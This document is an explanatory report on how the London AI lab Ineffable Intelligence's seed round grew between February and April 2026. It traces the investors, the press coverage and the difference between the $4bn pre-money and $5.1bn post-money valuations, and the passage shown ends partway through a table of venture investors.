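# How Ineffable Intelligence's Seed Round Grew from February to April 2026

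## The company, its founder and how a seed round works

Ineffable Intelligence is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London run by David Silver, a computer scientist who used to lead reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind. In the spring of 2026 it raised $1.1bn in a seed round, a company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. It was the largest seed round ever raised by a European company. On 17 February the Financial Times reported that Ineffable was raising about $1bn in a round led by the American venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* put the valuation at about $4bn before the new money. The company announced the finished deal on 27 April. Its lawyers, in Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), gave a valuation of $5.1bn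 after the new money and named two leads, Sequoia and Lightspeed Venture Partners. The main change in those ten weeks was to the list of investors, which grew from one lead and three technology companies in talks to at least a dozen names. The price hardly moved, because adding the $1.1bn raised to the February valuation gives about $5.1bn.

### David Silver and the superlearner

Silver joined DeepMind soon after its founding in 2010. He had known Demis Hassabis, one of its founders, since they were students at Cambridge. At DeepMind he worked on many of the systems that made the laboratory famous. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, at the board game Go in 2016. AlphaZero played Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi better than any human. In 2019 AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II, which is harder than Go in that players cannot see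 the full state of the match. More recently, AlphaProof solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver is also a co-author of the 2023 paper that introduced Gemini, Google's family of language models, so he has first-hand experience of the approach he now argues against. He remains a professor at University College London.

On 30 January 2026, the magazine Fortune reported that Silver had left DeepMind and that the company had told its staff earlier that month (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). Silver had been on sabbatical for some time and never returned, which is probably why other outlets date his departure to late 2025.

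Most of this work relies on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. In Go the reward is the result of the game. A win makes the program more likely to repeat the moves that led to it and a loss makes it less likely, so nobody has to tell it what a good move looks like. In self-play the program plays a copy of itself, so it never runs out of games or of opponents at its own level. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the Sequoia partners Huang and Lin explain their investment and report that AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned from self-play alone, raised the system's Elo rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. With a gap of 1,300 points, the weaker side should win fewer than one game in a thousand. The result matters to Silver's argument because the stronger program was the one that had never studied a human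 game.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, start instead with pre-training, in which they take in vast amounts of text and learn to predict which words come next. Reinforcement learning comes later, often with feedback from people, which is sometimes just a thumbs up or thumbs down. SiliconANGLE's *New AI startup Ineffable Intelligence reportedly raising $1B funding round* (2026) describes a variant in which the trainers compare each response with a correct answer prepared in advance. Either way, someone must already know what a good answer is. Kahn illustrates the problem with the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee. Expert commentators were sure the move was a mistake, and human graders might well have marked it down, but it turned out to be a key to the win.

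Ineffable wants to build a system it calls the superlearner, which would learn everything from its own experience, without pre-training or human data. It would start with elementary motor skills in an environment the company builds, and would keep learning indefinitely. Huang and Lin imagine it deriving the laws of physics from first principles. The company goes further in PR Newswire's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (2026), saying the superlearner should rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology and then go beyond them. In an earlier paper on the "Era of Experience", Silver and the computer scientist Richard Sutton predicted that agents would come to learn mainly from experience, and that this experience would far outgrow the stock of human data. In *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, written for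 the venture firm EQT Ventures, Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues point to evolution as a precedent, since it produced intelligence with no earlier intelligence to imitate and only survival as feedback.

The idea also partly explains why a new laboratory would want a billion dollars at once. Unlike a language model, which learns from text that already exists, a superlearner has to generate its experience, evaluate it and learn from it at roughly the same time, which takes an enormous amount of computing.

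Investors had little else to examine. Ineffable had no product in February, and so no revenue on which to base a valuation. It still had no product in September, when Constantin (2026) looked at the company again in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*. In *The Superlearner*, the venture firm Index Ventures called its investment "in some ways" the "ultimate people bet", and Huang and Lin conceded that the timeline was uncertain and the bet "genuinely contrarian". Investors' announcements are advertising for the companies they have just bought into, so these admissions deserve more weight than the praise around them. The investors were betting on Silver's record and on a research programme, and researchers disagree about whether that programme can work outside games and mathematics.

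### Who set up the company

George "Geordie" Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and technology investor, set up the company in November 2025, not Silver. Kahn (2026) reported this in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, using Companies House, the public register of British companies. Rose had co-founded the quantum computing company D-Wave in 1999 and later ran the robotics company Sanctuary AI, which ousted him as chief executive, The Logic reported. An unofficial copy of the register, CorpSignals' *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd*, gives the incorporation date as 19 November and the registered office as an address in Altrincham, near Manchester, that 1,399 companies use. New companies often use such addresses before they have staff or premises.

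Silver became a director on 16 January 2026. BeBeez's *Ineffable Intelligence lands historic $1.1 billion seed round at $5.1 billion valuation* (2026) quotes a blog post he wrote the day before, which said the world needed a place for the "full ambition of the reinforcement learning paradigm". A month after Silver's appointment, Rose was no longer a "person with significant control", the register's term for someone who holds more than a quarter of the shares or votes, or controls the company in some other way. Rose stayed on the board until July, and so was a director throughout the fundraising. The CorpSignals copy, from late spring, lists a single controlling owner with 75% or more, a British resident whose entry dates from early 2026. It doesn't name the owner, but the residence and timing fit Silver.

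The company plays down Rose's part. A spokesperson told Kahn that Rose was a friend of Silver's who helped him get the company running and then became an adviser, and that Silver does not consider him a cofounder. Rose's own web page and LinkedIn profile give a similar account, calling him a "founding advisor". The register doesn't settle the question because it lists directors and owners, not founders. In April, investors were backing Silver alone, but he has since used the word "cofounder" loosely. Six new recruits became "cofounders" in September 2026, though Constantin points out that none of them founded the company. Four came from DeepMind and one from Flying Fish, the Seattle venture firm that was Ineffable's first investor.

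This history also explains why sources differ slightly on when the company was founded. BeBeez gives 2026, which fits Silver's arrival, and SiliconANGLE gives November 2025, which fits the paperwork.

### From a price to a public announcement

In a seed round, a company creates new shares and sells them to investors for cash. The cash goes to the company, not the founder.

The founder first needs a lead investor, who negotiates the price and main terms. The two sides usually record these in a term sheet, a short, mostly non-binding document. Sequoia seems to have been near this point in February. It was leading the round, but The Decoder noted that negotiations were still going on and the terms could change. Sometimes two investors share the lead, as Sequoia and Lightspeed did by April.

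Other investors then decide whether to buy on the terms the lead has agreed. They usually accept the price and discuss only how many shares each of them gets. All the investors in a round make up its syndicate. A syndicate can grow considerably without renegotiating the price, because newcomers either divide the shares already on offer or persuade the company to sell more at the same price. In April the British Business Bank, the government's development bank, which invested $20m in Ineffable, named ten investors besides itself and the government's Sovereign AI Fund. It did not present the list as complete.

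The investors then sign an agreement to buy the shares, and the company normally adopts new articles of association, its internal rulebook, which set out the rights the new shares carry. The law firm Cooley acted for Ineffable. Another firm, Ashurst, had one team acting for Google and another for the two British public investors. Each extra party with its own lawyers can slow this stage down, even when nobody disputes the price.

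The company can then issue the new shares, which British law calls an allotment. Under section 555 of the Companies Act 2006, it must report the allotment within a month on Companies House's *Return of allotment of shares* (2026). For example, according to its Companies House entry, another company allotted shares on 8 January 2025, and the notice reached the register on 22 January along with the new articles.

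CorpSignals lists Ineffable share allotments on 12 March, 7 April and 8 May 2026. The list doesn't include amounts or buyers, so it doesn't show which investor received shares on which day, and the March allotment may not belong to the main round. The May allotment came eleven days after the announcement.

No law sets when a private company must announce a funding round. It may wait for weeks after signing, until the lawyers have finished or a date suits everyone involved, or it may announce the round before all the shares have been issued. Ineffable may have announced before then, because on 27 April the government wrote in *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* that its two investors "will co-invest". Press offices use the future tense loosely, so the phrase is weak evidence by itself, but it fits an allotment in May. The announcement date is also a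 poor guide to when the lead investor agreed the price, which could have happened at almost any point in the preceding weeks.

### Pre-money and post-money valuation

Investors express the price of a round as a valuation of the whole company, either pre-money or post-money. The pre-money valuation is the agreed value of the company before the new investment, and the post-money valuation is that value plus the new investment.

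Take an invented company with 8 million shares. The lead agrees a pre-money valuation of $8m, which makes each share worth $1. The company sells 2 million new shares for $2m. There are now 10 million shares at $1 each, so the post-money valuation is $10m, and the new investors own 2 million of the 10 million shares, or 20%. In general:

- price per share = pre-money valuation ÷ number of shares before the round
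- new investors' stake = new investment ÷ post-money valuation

Nobody has paid $10m for this company. Investors have paid $2m for a fifth of it, and the rest of the figure is multiplication.

Now suppose more investors join before the deal closes, and the company sells 3 million new shares instead of 2 million, still at $1 each. The pre-money valuation is still $8m, but the post-money valuation is now $11m, and the new investors hold about 27%. Someone who read "$8m" in one newspaper and "$11m" in another might conclude that the company's price had risen by more than a third, although every buyer paid the same $1 per share.

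The count of existing shares usually includes some that the company has set aside for future staff. If the lead investor insists on setting aside another million, the same $8m valuation is divided among 9 million shares, and the share price drops to about 89 cents. An unchanged pre-money valuation is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the share price hasn't changed.

Press reports often give a valuation without saying whether it is pre-money or post-money. In February, The Next Web's *David Silver is chasing superhuman intelligence with a $1bn seed* (2026) specified that Ineffable's $4bn valuation was pre-money. SiliconANGLE and Sifted's *Ex-DeepMind scientist seeks $1bn for ‘superhuman intelligence’ startup* (2026) gave the same number without a label, so someone who read only those two couldn't tell whether it included the $1bn being raised.

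## From the first cheque to the February report

Ineffable's first outside money came from Flying Fish Partners, a small venture capital firm in Seattle. In the week of the April announcement, the Seattle technology news site GeekWire reported that Flying Fish had written the company's first cheque "just four months ago". That puts the cheque around New Year, when Ineffable was about six weeks old. Four months is a round figure, so the date could be off by a few weeks. If it is roughly right, Flying Fish paid before Silver joined the board on 16 January or very soon after, while Geordie Rose was still listed on the register as a person with significant control.

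The firm was an unlikely investor in a billion-dollar round. GeekWire puts its assets under management, the money it invests for others, at less than $250m. F4 Fund's *Flying Fish Partners*, a third-party profile for founders seeking investors, lists $132m under management and usual cheques of $250,000 to $2m, though it may be out of date. Even on GeekWire's figure, Ineffable's round was more than four times the amount Flying Fish manages. The law firm Goodwin (2026), which acted for Flying Fish in April, describes it as a specialist in AI start-ups at the pre-seed and seed stages. Pre-seed money comes before the seed round and typically pays for the first salaries and legal bills.

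### How Flying Fish reached Silver

Frank Chang, Flying Fish's managing director, told GeekWire by email that the firm had been preparing for an investment like this "for years". In 2020 it wrote one of the first cheques for Phaidra, a Seattle AI company whose founders include two former DeepMind engineers, Jim Gao and Vedavyas Panneershelvam. Early investors tend to meet their founders' former colleagues, who in this case were some of the most sought-after researchers in the field. Chang and his partners Heather Redman and Geoff Harris followed up the introductions by hosting coffees and dinners for AI researchers in London. Chang had heard that founders in a WhatsApp group called "Ex-DeepMind" posted about which Flying Fish dinner they had been invited to.

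According to GeekWire, Heather Gorham, then a principal at the firm, approached Silver after he published "The Era of Experience", his paper with Richard Sutton. She and Chang then built a relationship with him and discussed the company's goals, strategy and recruiting. The Phaidra investment also gave them some credibility with Silver and the people around him.

It isn't clear when Gorham first approached Silver. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind, InstaDeep*, dates the approach to early 2024 and credits GeekWire, but GeekWire's account gives no year. Silver and Sutton released the paper in April 2025, so Gorham can't have been responding to it in early 2024. Either she first got in touch for some other reason or the 2024 date is wrong. Flying Fish had been talking to Silver for nearly two years when it wrote the cheque if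 the 2024 date is right, but for eight or nine months at most if Gorham approached him after the paper came out.

Almost all of this comes from Chang, who had a reason to present the deal as the result of long preparation, because a venture firm attracts founders and money with its reputation for finding good companies early. Kahn tells a similar story but relies on GeekWire, so the story has only one real source. The outline is still believable, because Flying Fish did invest first and Gorham did end up working for Silver.

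Neither GeekWire nor Kahn gives the size of the first cheque or explains what Flying Fish received for it, and Chang declined to disclose how much the firm has invested in Ineffable. Flying Fish may have bought shares outright. Another common arrangement at this stage is to pay in advance for shares that the company will issue later, at a discount to the price in the next round. This lets the two sides avoid agreeing a valuation for such a new company. If the next round priced shares at $1 and the discount was 20%, an investor who had paid $1m in advance would get 1.25 million shares at 80 cents each.

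If Flying Fish bought shares outright around New Year, it probably paid far less for each one than Sequoia did. If it paid in advance, its advantage may have been no more than the discount. The earliest share allotment that CorpSignals lists is dated 12 March, more than two months after the likely date of the cheque. That fits a payment in advance, but the site shows only the latest filings, so there may have been an earlier one.

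### A special purpose vehicle for the April round

Flying Fish invested again in the main round, with the biggest cheque in its ten-year history. GeekWire reported that the firm provided much of the money through a special purpose vehicle, a fund set up to make a single investment, because the sum was so large.

At the April valuation of $5.1bn, a 1% stake cost $51m. That is more than a fifth of all the money Flying Fish manages by GeekWire's figure, and nearly two-fifths by F4 Fund's. Much of that money would already be in other companies. A venture fund's investors also expect the firm to spread their money over many start-ups, since most fail, and the fund's rules usually cap the share that can go into any one company.

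The firm can get round the cap with a special purpose vehicle, which lets its existing backers, and sometimes outsiders, put extra money into one named company. The vehicle pools their money and buys the shares, so the company gains one new shareholder instead of dozens. If the company is sold or goes public, the vehicle passes on the proceeds, usually after the firm has taken fees and part of the profit. The backers choose the risk knowingly, but if the company fails, the vehicle has no other investments to offset the loss. GeekWire doesn't identify the backers in this case. "Flying Fish" may represent many people, so the list of investors may understate how many bought into Ineffable.

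Goodwin's team represented Flying Fish and two other venture firms, Evantic and BOND, and the law firm also represented other investors in the round. One team can more easily represent several investors when they all accept the same terms than when each negotiates its own. This suggests that Flying Fish accepted the terms Sequoia and Lightspeed had agreed, even though it had invested first.

Chang justified those terms by arguing that language models can't reach superintelligence but that Ineffable's approach might. If it worked, he told GeekWire, the returns would be "well worth it" even at more than $5bn. GeekWire compared Ineffable with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Buyers were then valuing Anthropic at $1tn on secondary markets, where existing shareholders sell their shares. If Ineffable reached $1tn, it would be worth about 196 times its April valuation. An investor who expected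 either that outcome or a total loss would break even on average if the chance of success were about one in 200. The break-even chance would be higher in practice, because later rounds would shrink the investor's stake and the money would be tied up for years.

This reasoning can justify almost any price, because nobody can tell whether a laboratory with no product has a one in 50 chance of success or a one in 500 chance, and that difference decides whether the shares are a bargain or a bad buy. Perhaps for that reason, Chang talked at least as much about Silver himself. He called him "down to earth" and driven by the mission, and said that Silver had promised to give whatever he makes from his Ineffable shares to charity.

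By the week of the announcement, Gorham, who had courted Silver for Flying Fish, had left the firm for Ineffable. GeekWire reported that her LinkedIn profile listed her on the company's founding team, and in September she became one of the six recruits whom the company calls cofounders. Her profile now describes her work as "compute, fundraising, and operations". Kahn reports that she also helped to secure the computing deal with Google Cloud that Ineffable announced in July. Neither outlet gives the date of her move, so she may have been at either company while Flying Fish was arranging its April investment.

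### Fortune's report and the race to invest

The fundraising became public on 30 January, in Fortune's report on Silver's departure. Kahn wrote that Ineffable was recruiting researchers and seeking venture capital, citing one unnamed person with direct knowledge of Silver's plans for both points. A DeepMind spokesperson confirmed the departure by email. Silver's personal web page gave an Ineffable email address, although it still described him as leading DeepMind's reinforcement learning team. Kahn couldn't reach Silver.

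The article gave no amount, valuation or investor names. It also did not indicate that Flying Fish had, by Chang's account, invested about a month earlier. A reader at the end of January would have thought Ineffable was still looking for its first investor.

Larger firms were already interested, or soon would be. According to The Decoder's account of a later Financial Times report, Silver's departure set off "a fierce competition among investors", and two Sequoia partners, Alfred Lin and Sonya Huang, flew to London to meet him. Lin is one of the firm's most senior people, so the trip was a sign of how much Sequoia wanted the deal. He and Huang also signed Sequoia's announcement in April, which suggests that they handled the investment from start to finish.

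The Decoder doesn't date the trip, but only 18 days passed between Fortune's article and the report that Sequoia was leading the round. In that time Sequoia would have had to meet Silver, assess his plans, settle on a price and beat its rivals. Sequoia more likely knew of Silver's plans before the public did, since he had been on sabbatical for months, though a firm can move that fast when it badly wants a deal.

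Competing offers strengthen a founder's position considerably, because he can ask each firm to beat the others on both price and control, for example by giving up a board seat or a veto over future decisions. Competition matters more than usual for a company like Ineffable, which had no revenue to justify a price, so rival offers were the best available guide to what its shares would fetch.

The word "fierce" calls for a little caution, because the coverage doesn't name the losing bidders or describe their offers, and talk of a scramble helps anyone trying to sell shares. The trip to London is better evidence of competition, because it is a specific event involving two named people. So is the outcome, since several large venture firms that didn't get to lead the round still invested in it.

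### What the Financial Times reported

The Financial Times published its report on Tuesday 17 February, and other outlets soon repeated the main points. They gave the same amount, about $1bn, which was a target because Ineffable was still raising the money. The Decoder, citing the data company PitchBook, wrote that a round of that size would be a European record, while Sifted wrote that it "could" be one.

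PYMNTS's *Former Google DeepMind Scientist Targets $4 Billion Valuation for New AI Lab* reported that the round was "expected" to value the company at $4bn, excluding the new investment. Sifted wrote that the round "values" Ineffable at around $4bn, which presents a figure still under negotiation as settled.

Sequoia was the only lead investor named in the February coverage. Lightspeed, which was co-leading the round by April, doesn't appear in it. Lightspeed may have been one of the competing firms, or it may have joined the talks later.

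The coverage also named Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as possible investors, but outlets differed on how close they were to investing. The Decoder and The Next Web described them as "in talks", which implies that they were discussing terms with Ineffable. Sifted said only that they were "considering" an investment, which does not imply any contact with the company. SiliconANGLE wrote that they "could reportedly chip in". The Next Web also went beyond its own reporting when it questioned whether Sequoia and its partners would "follow through on their commitments", since nobody had reported a commitment from any of the three. Two of the three, Nvidia and Google, eventually invested.

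All of this came from anonymous sources, whom Sifted describes as "people with knowledge of the deal". That could include people at Ineffable, Sequoia, a rival firm or one of the technology companies. Someone close to Ineffable might want to attract more investors by showing that Sequoia was already involved, while a losing bidder might want to draw attention to the price. Sifted asked Ineffable for comment and printed no reply. It quoted Ashish Patel of the investment bank Houlihan Lokey, who saw the round as a good sign for British and European technology, but he was commenting on the news, not confirming it.

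PYMNTS, The Decoder, Sifted and SiliconANGLE all credit the Financial Times, so they add no independent evidence for the story. Two days later, The Next Web credited "industry sources familiar with the deal" and didn't mention the newspaper. It was more likely repeating the same report than using its own sources, because it gave the same amount, valuation, lead investor and three companies, with no new detail about the deal.

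PYMNTS, like The Decoder, passed on the warning that the terms could change. Sifted and SiliconANGLE left it out, though their use of "reportedly" signalled some uncertainty. The warning was fair, as the amount rose by about a tenth and a second lead investor joined. The report otherwise held up well. Sequoia did lead the round and the final valuation was consistent with the one reported in February, so whoever spoke to the newspaper knew the deal.

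The biggest gap in the February coverage was the rest of the syndicate. After the April announcement, UKTN (2026) published a list of investors that included five venture firms besides Sequoia, Lightspeed and Flying Fish, and two British public investors. None of these seven had been named in February. They may have joined afterwards, or they may already have been in talks that the newspaper's sources didn't know about or chose not to mention.

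The table sorts the terms and investors by their status in the five February articles. None of the terms was final, but Sequoia's role was the closest to being agreed.

| Term or investor | Status in February | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Sequoia as lead investor | Agreed, subject to final terms | In four of the five articles; PYMNTS doesn't name a lead |
| Amount of about $1bn | Under discussion | A target for a round still in progress |
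| Valuation of about $4bn | Under discussion | "Expected", according to PYMNTS and The Decoder |
| Nvidia, Google and Microsoft | Under discussion | "In talks" or only "considering", depending on the outlet |
| Lightspeed as co-lead | Not mentioned | Named as co-lead in April |
| Flying Fish | Not mentioned | Had already written the first cheque |
| Index, EQT, Evantic, DST Global and BOND | Not mentioned | On UKTN's list in April |
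| Sovereign AI Fund and British Business Bank | Not mentioned | On UKTN's list in April |
| Closing date, board seats and voting rights | Not mentioned | |

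## What the $4bn and $5.1bn valuations measure

The February valuation of $4bn was pre-money and the April valuation of $5.1bn is post-money, so the $1.1bn difference is the cash that investors put into the company in this round. It is not evidence that Ineffable's value rose by more than a quarter in ten weeks.

### The evidence for each label

The Financial Times originally reported that the February valuation of $4bn excluded the new investment. The Decoder and PYMNTS repeated this. Sifted and SiliconANGLE left it out, but neither wrote that the $4bn included the $1bn investment.

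The April coverage was vaguer, even though the company had announced the deal by then. Muvija M, reporting for Reuters, attributed the $5.1bn valuation to Ineffable without specifying whether it was pre-money or post-money. Neither SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026) nor Quartz (2026) specified this either. The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence* repeated the pre-money figure from February and suggested that $5.1bn was probably the post-money valuation, "or an updated final close figure", which would allow for a higher price. The article didn't give the size of the round, so readers couldn't subtract it from $5.1bn and see that the result supports the post-money explanation.

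Cooley's announcement supplies the missing label, calling the $5.1bn a post-money valuation. The firm represented Ineffable and worked on the documents that fixed the price, and corporate lawyers are unlikely to use that term loosely. The announcement carries a standard notice that it may count as advertising and may contain mistakes, but the arithmetic supports the label. Subtracting the $1.1bn raised from $5.1bn gives the $4bn pre-money valuation that anonymous sources described in February. If either label were wrong, that match would be a coincidence.

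Journalists have no fixed convention for whether a startup's valuation includes the money it has just raised. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) gave the valuation of the Paris laboratory AMI "not including dollars raised". Three months later, Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026) gave that company's valuation "including the money raised". Anyone who saw the two numbers without those phrases could unknowingly compare a pre-money valuation with a post-money one.

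### Working through the numbers

In February, the expected pre-money valuation was $4.0bn and the fundraising target was $1.0bn. Adding them gives a post-money valuation of $5.0bn, so the new investors would have owned 20% of the company ($1.0bn ÷ $5.0bn).

The $5.1bn reported in April is a post-money valuation. Subtracting the $1.1bn raised gives a pre-money valuation of $4.0bn, and the new investors own 1.1 ÷ 5.1, or about 21.6%. The pre-money valuation therefore stayed at about $4.0bn from February to April, while the post-money valuation rose from about $5.0bn to $5.1bn because investors put in about $100m more.

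Suppose Ineffable had 100 million shares before the round. At a pre-money valuation of $4bn, each share would be worth $40. Raising $1bn at that price would mean selling 25 million new shares, and raising $1.1bn would mean selling 27.5 million. Silver and the other existing shareholders would have kept 80% of the company under the February terms and about 78.4% under the April terms. The extra $100m would have reduced their ownership by about 1.6 percentage points without changing the share price.

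If the $4bn had already included the new money, the February pre-money valuation would have been only $3bn, or $30 a share, and the price would have risen by a third by April. Mistaking the $5.1bn for a pre-money valuation would instead give a rise of 27.5%. The table shows all four cases, again assuming 100 million existing shares.

| Case | Pre-money | New money | Post-money | Stake sold | Price per share |
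|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, as The Decoder and PYMNTS reported it | $4.0bn | $1.0bn | $5.0bn | 20% | $40 |
| April, as Cooley reported it | $4.0bn | $1.1bn | $5.1bn | 21.6% | $40 |
| February, if the $4bn had included the new money | $3.0bn | $1.0bn | $4.0bn | 25% | $30 |
| April, if the $5.1bn had excluded the new money | $5.1bn | $1.1bn | $6.2bn | 17.7% | $51 |

If the price rose by a third, that would suggest that the investors who appeared after February had bid it up. If it stayed flat, they more likely accepted terms that Silver and Sequoia had already worked out. Investors did compete for the deal, but any effect on the price had probably come by the time the Financial Times reported it.

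### How much the share price could still have moved

The published figures are all round numbers, so the price may have changed slightly. If Cooley's figures are correct to the nearest $100m, Ineffable raised between $1.05bn and $1.15bn at a post-money valuation between $5.05bn and $5.15bn. The pre-money valuation would then be between $3.9bn and $4.1bn, and the stake sold between 20.4% and 22.8%.

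The February figure is less precise. If "about $4bn" covers $3.75bn to $4.25bn, the pre-money valuation could have fallen by up to 8% or risen by up to 9%. Even if it covers $3.5bn to $4.5bn, the valuation could have risen by at most 17%, about half the rise implied by the $3bn reading.

A larger reserve of shares for future staff could make a bigger difference, because it would come out of the $4bn. Suppose the 100 million shares in the example included no reserve, and the April investors insisted on one equal to 10% of the company after the round. The reserve would take up $510m of the $4bn, leaving the existing shares worth $3.49bn, or $34.90 each. That is almost 13% less than they would be worth without the reserve, yet neither headline valuation would change. The investors would still own 21.6%, while the existing shareholders would have 68.4% instead of 78.4%. A laboratory that recruits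 from Google DeepMind probably needs a large reserve, although the February terms may already have allowed for one.

Flying Fish's first cheque complicates the figures further if it was an advance payment for shares. Such agreements often cap the valuation at which the payment turns into shares, and a cap can be worth far more to the investor than a discount. With a hypothetical cap of $100m, a $2m payment would buy 2% of the company before the main round. At a pre-money valuation of $4bn, that stake is worth $80m. The $4bn would normally include those shares, which lowers the price per share by about 2%. Ineffable might also have counted the $2m towards the $1.1bn, so that slightly less than $1.1bn was new cash. Both effects are small compared with the rounding in the figures.

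A start-up can also sell shares at two prices in the same round and announce only the valuation based on the higher price. In the 100-million-share example, investors could put in $1bn at $30 a share and then another $100m at $37.50. Multiplying all 136 million shares by $37.50 gives a post-money valuation of $5.1bn, though investors in the round paid less than $31 a share on average. Gizmodo, commenting on a Wall Street Journal report about how AI companies set their valuations, gave the extreme example of a lemonade stand that is worth a quadrillion dollars on paper because someone paid $1 for a small enough fraction of it.

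I found no evidence in the coverage of Ineffable that the round had two prices, and the February report is evidence against it. That report put the pre-money valuation at $4bn when Sequoia was the only known lead investor, so Sequoia doesn't seem to have been negotiating for a much lower price than the one Cooley's figures imply.

### What investors were valuing

The $5.1bn valuation consists of $1.1bn in cash from the round and $4bn for everything else, which was mostly Silver, the people he could recruit and a research plan. The cash made the company worth $1.1bn more even if its research hadn't advanced, so the $4bn is the figure that reflects what investors thought of the company and whether they changed their minds between February and April.

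Investors paid $1.1bn, although The Next Web wrote in April that they were "paying $5.1 billion" for the possibility that Silver is right. Ineffable still had most of the $1.1bn in the bank or was about to receive it. The cash part of the valuation will shrink as the company spends the money on computing and salaries. To remain worth $5.1bn, it has to turn that spending into research results or technology worth at least as much.

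The valuation doesn't fall as the company spends the money it raised, because it changes only when someone buys shares at a different price. In September, the summary above Kahn's article in Fortune still described Ineffable as valued at $5bn, which is almost certainly April's $5.1bn rounded down.

Even the $4bn valuation assumes that every share is equally valuable. Venture investors usually buy preference shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Suppose the superlearner failed and another company bought Ineffable for $1.1bn. If the investors in this round held ordinary shares, they would receive 21.6% of that, or about $237m. With the usual preference, they could take the entire $1.1bn, leaving nothing for Silver and his staff.

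A share with that protection is worth more than one without it, so the price investors paid for their shares overstates the value of Silver's. If Ineffable sold preference shares, as seems likely, the company was worth somewhat less than $4bn before the round. This doesn't affect the comparison between February and April unless the protection changed. It may have, because a founder with several offers can ask for weaker protections instead of a higher price, and the headline valuation wouldn't show that.

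### When the round closed

A round closes when the investors pay and the company issues their shares. Large rounds often have more than one closing, with the lead investors paying first and others following over several weeks. Quartz reported on 27 April that Silver "has closed" the round, but didn't say when. Muvija M reported that the British Business Bank said the same day that it had already invested, which makes the government's phrase "will co-invest" weaker evidence that the deal was unfinished.

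CorpSignals lists share allotments on 12 March, 7 April and 8 May, which are a useful lead but don't establish a closing date. The site warns that some of its numbers may be inaccurate. It takes the dates from the titles of Ineffable's statements of capital, and they are the dates of the allotments, not the dates Ineffable filed the paperwork. The Companies Act 2006 gives companies one month to report an allotment, so Ineffable had until early June to report the last of the three.

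The dates are compatible with several different accounts of the round:

- The main investors received their shares in March or April, and the May allotment went to latecomers or to staff.
- Sequoia and Lightspeed went first in April and the rest of the syndicate followed in May.
- Ineffable announced the round before it had issued any of the main shares, and the May allotment covered all of them.

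The length of the documents is weak evidence of a large allotment in May. CorpSignals lists three pages each for March and April but eight for May. A company has to describe the rights of each class of share separately, so the longer document could mean that Ineffable was issuing a new class, such as preference shares for this round's investors. In that case, the March and April allotments might have been preparatory, or have gone to Flying Fish in return for its first cheque. But the extra pages could equally come from wordier descriptions of the same rights.

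The documents themselves would show much more. When a company reports an allotment to Companies House, it must give the date or range of dates, the class and number of new shares, and the amount paid for each one. That amount includes the share premium, the part of the price above the share's nominal value. The nominal value is a token sum, often a fraction of a penny, and doesn't indicate what the share is worth. The company must also describe each class's rights to vote, receive dividends and share in the proceeds if the company winds up. Those rights would help show whether the investors had the protection described above.

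The form also includes a statement of capital, which covers all the shares the company has issued, old and new. The official notes to Section 555 call it a "snapshot" of the company's total subscribed capital on a particular date.

Anyone could use those entries to check Cooley's valuation. In the 100-million-share example, the filings would list 27.5 million new shares at $40 each, worth $1.1bn, and 127.5 million shares in total, worth $5.1bn at the same price. The price might appear in pounds, because Companies House assumes pounds if a company doesn't enter another currency. At the rate The Next Web used in February, about £737m to $1bn, $40 would appear as roughly £29.50.

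The total would probably fall short of $5.1bn even if Cooley's figure is correct, because a valuation usually includes shares reserved for future staff, which don't appear in a statement of capital until the company issues them. If the reserve were 10% of the company, the issued shares would account for $4.59bn. A better test is whether investors paid the same price on each date. A lower price in March could be Flying Fish's discount, but if Ineffable sold large numbers of new shares at two different prices, that would suggest the $5.1bn reflects only the higher one. Ineffable could also have split its existing shares into smaller ones between two allotments, which would lower the price of each share without changing anyone's stake.

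The filings can't confirm the February price, because the two sides were still negotiating then and Ineffable may not have sold any shares on those terms. The filings also don't include the buyers' names. A British private company normally lists its shareholders in its first annual confirmation statement, due about a year after incorporation, which for Ineffable is around the start of December 2026.

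## How the venture capital firms came in

The April round had thirteen named investors, eight of them venture capital firms. The February coverage had mentioned only three of the thirteen: Sequoia, Nvidia and Google. Some angels, individuals who invest their own money, also bought shares, but their names aren't public.

Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) gives the fullest list of investors. Sriramagiri and colleagues at EQT Ventures name the same ones, and they should know because their firm invested in the round. The British Business Bank's list leaves out the angel investors and the Wellcome Trust, a London charity that funds health research from a large endowment. The government's fund, Sovereign AI (2026), confirmed its investment separately.

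| Investor | What it is | Role in April | In the February coverage? | People linked to the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia Capital | American venture firm | Co-lead | Yes, as the only lead | Alfred Lin, Sonya Huang |
| Lightspeed Venture Partners | American venture firm | Co-lead | No | Ravi Mhatre, Raviraj Jain, Antoine Moyroud |
| Index Ventures | Venture firm active in Europe and the US | Participant | No | Danny Rimer, Georgia Stevenson |
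| DST Global | Investor mainly in large, established internet companies | Participant | No | Not public |
| BOND | Technology investor, usually in companies that are already growing | Participant | No | Not public |
| EQT Ventures | Venture arm of the Swedish investment group EQT | Participant | No | Saiteja Sriramagiri, Ted Persson, Hampus Särnbratt and Sandra Malmberg signed its announcement |
| Evantic Capital | Venture firm founded in 2025 | Participant | No | Not public |
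| Flying Fish | Seattle seed investor | Participant; wrote the first cheque | No | Frank Chang, Heather Gorham |
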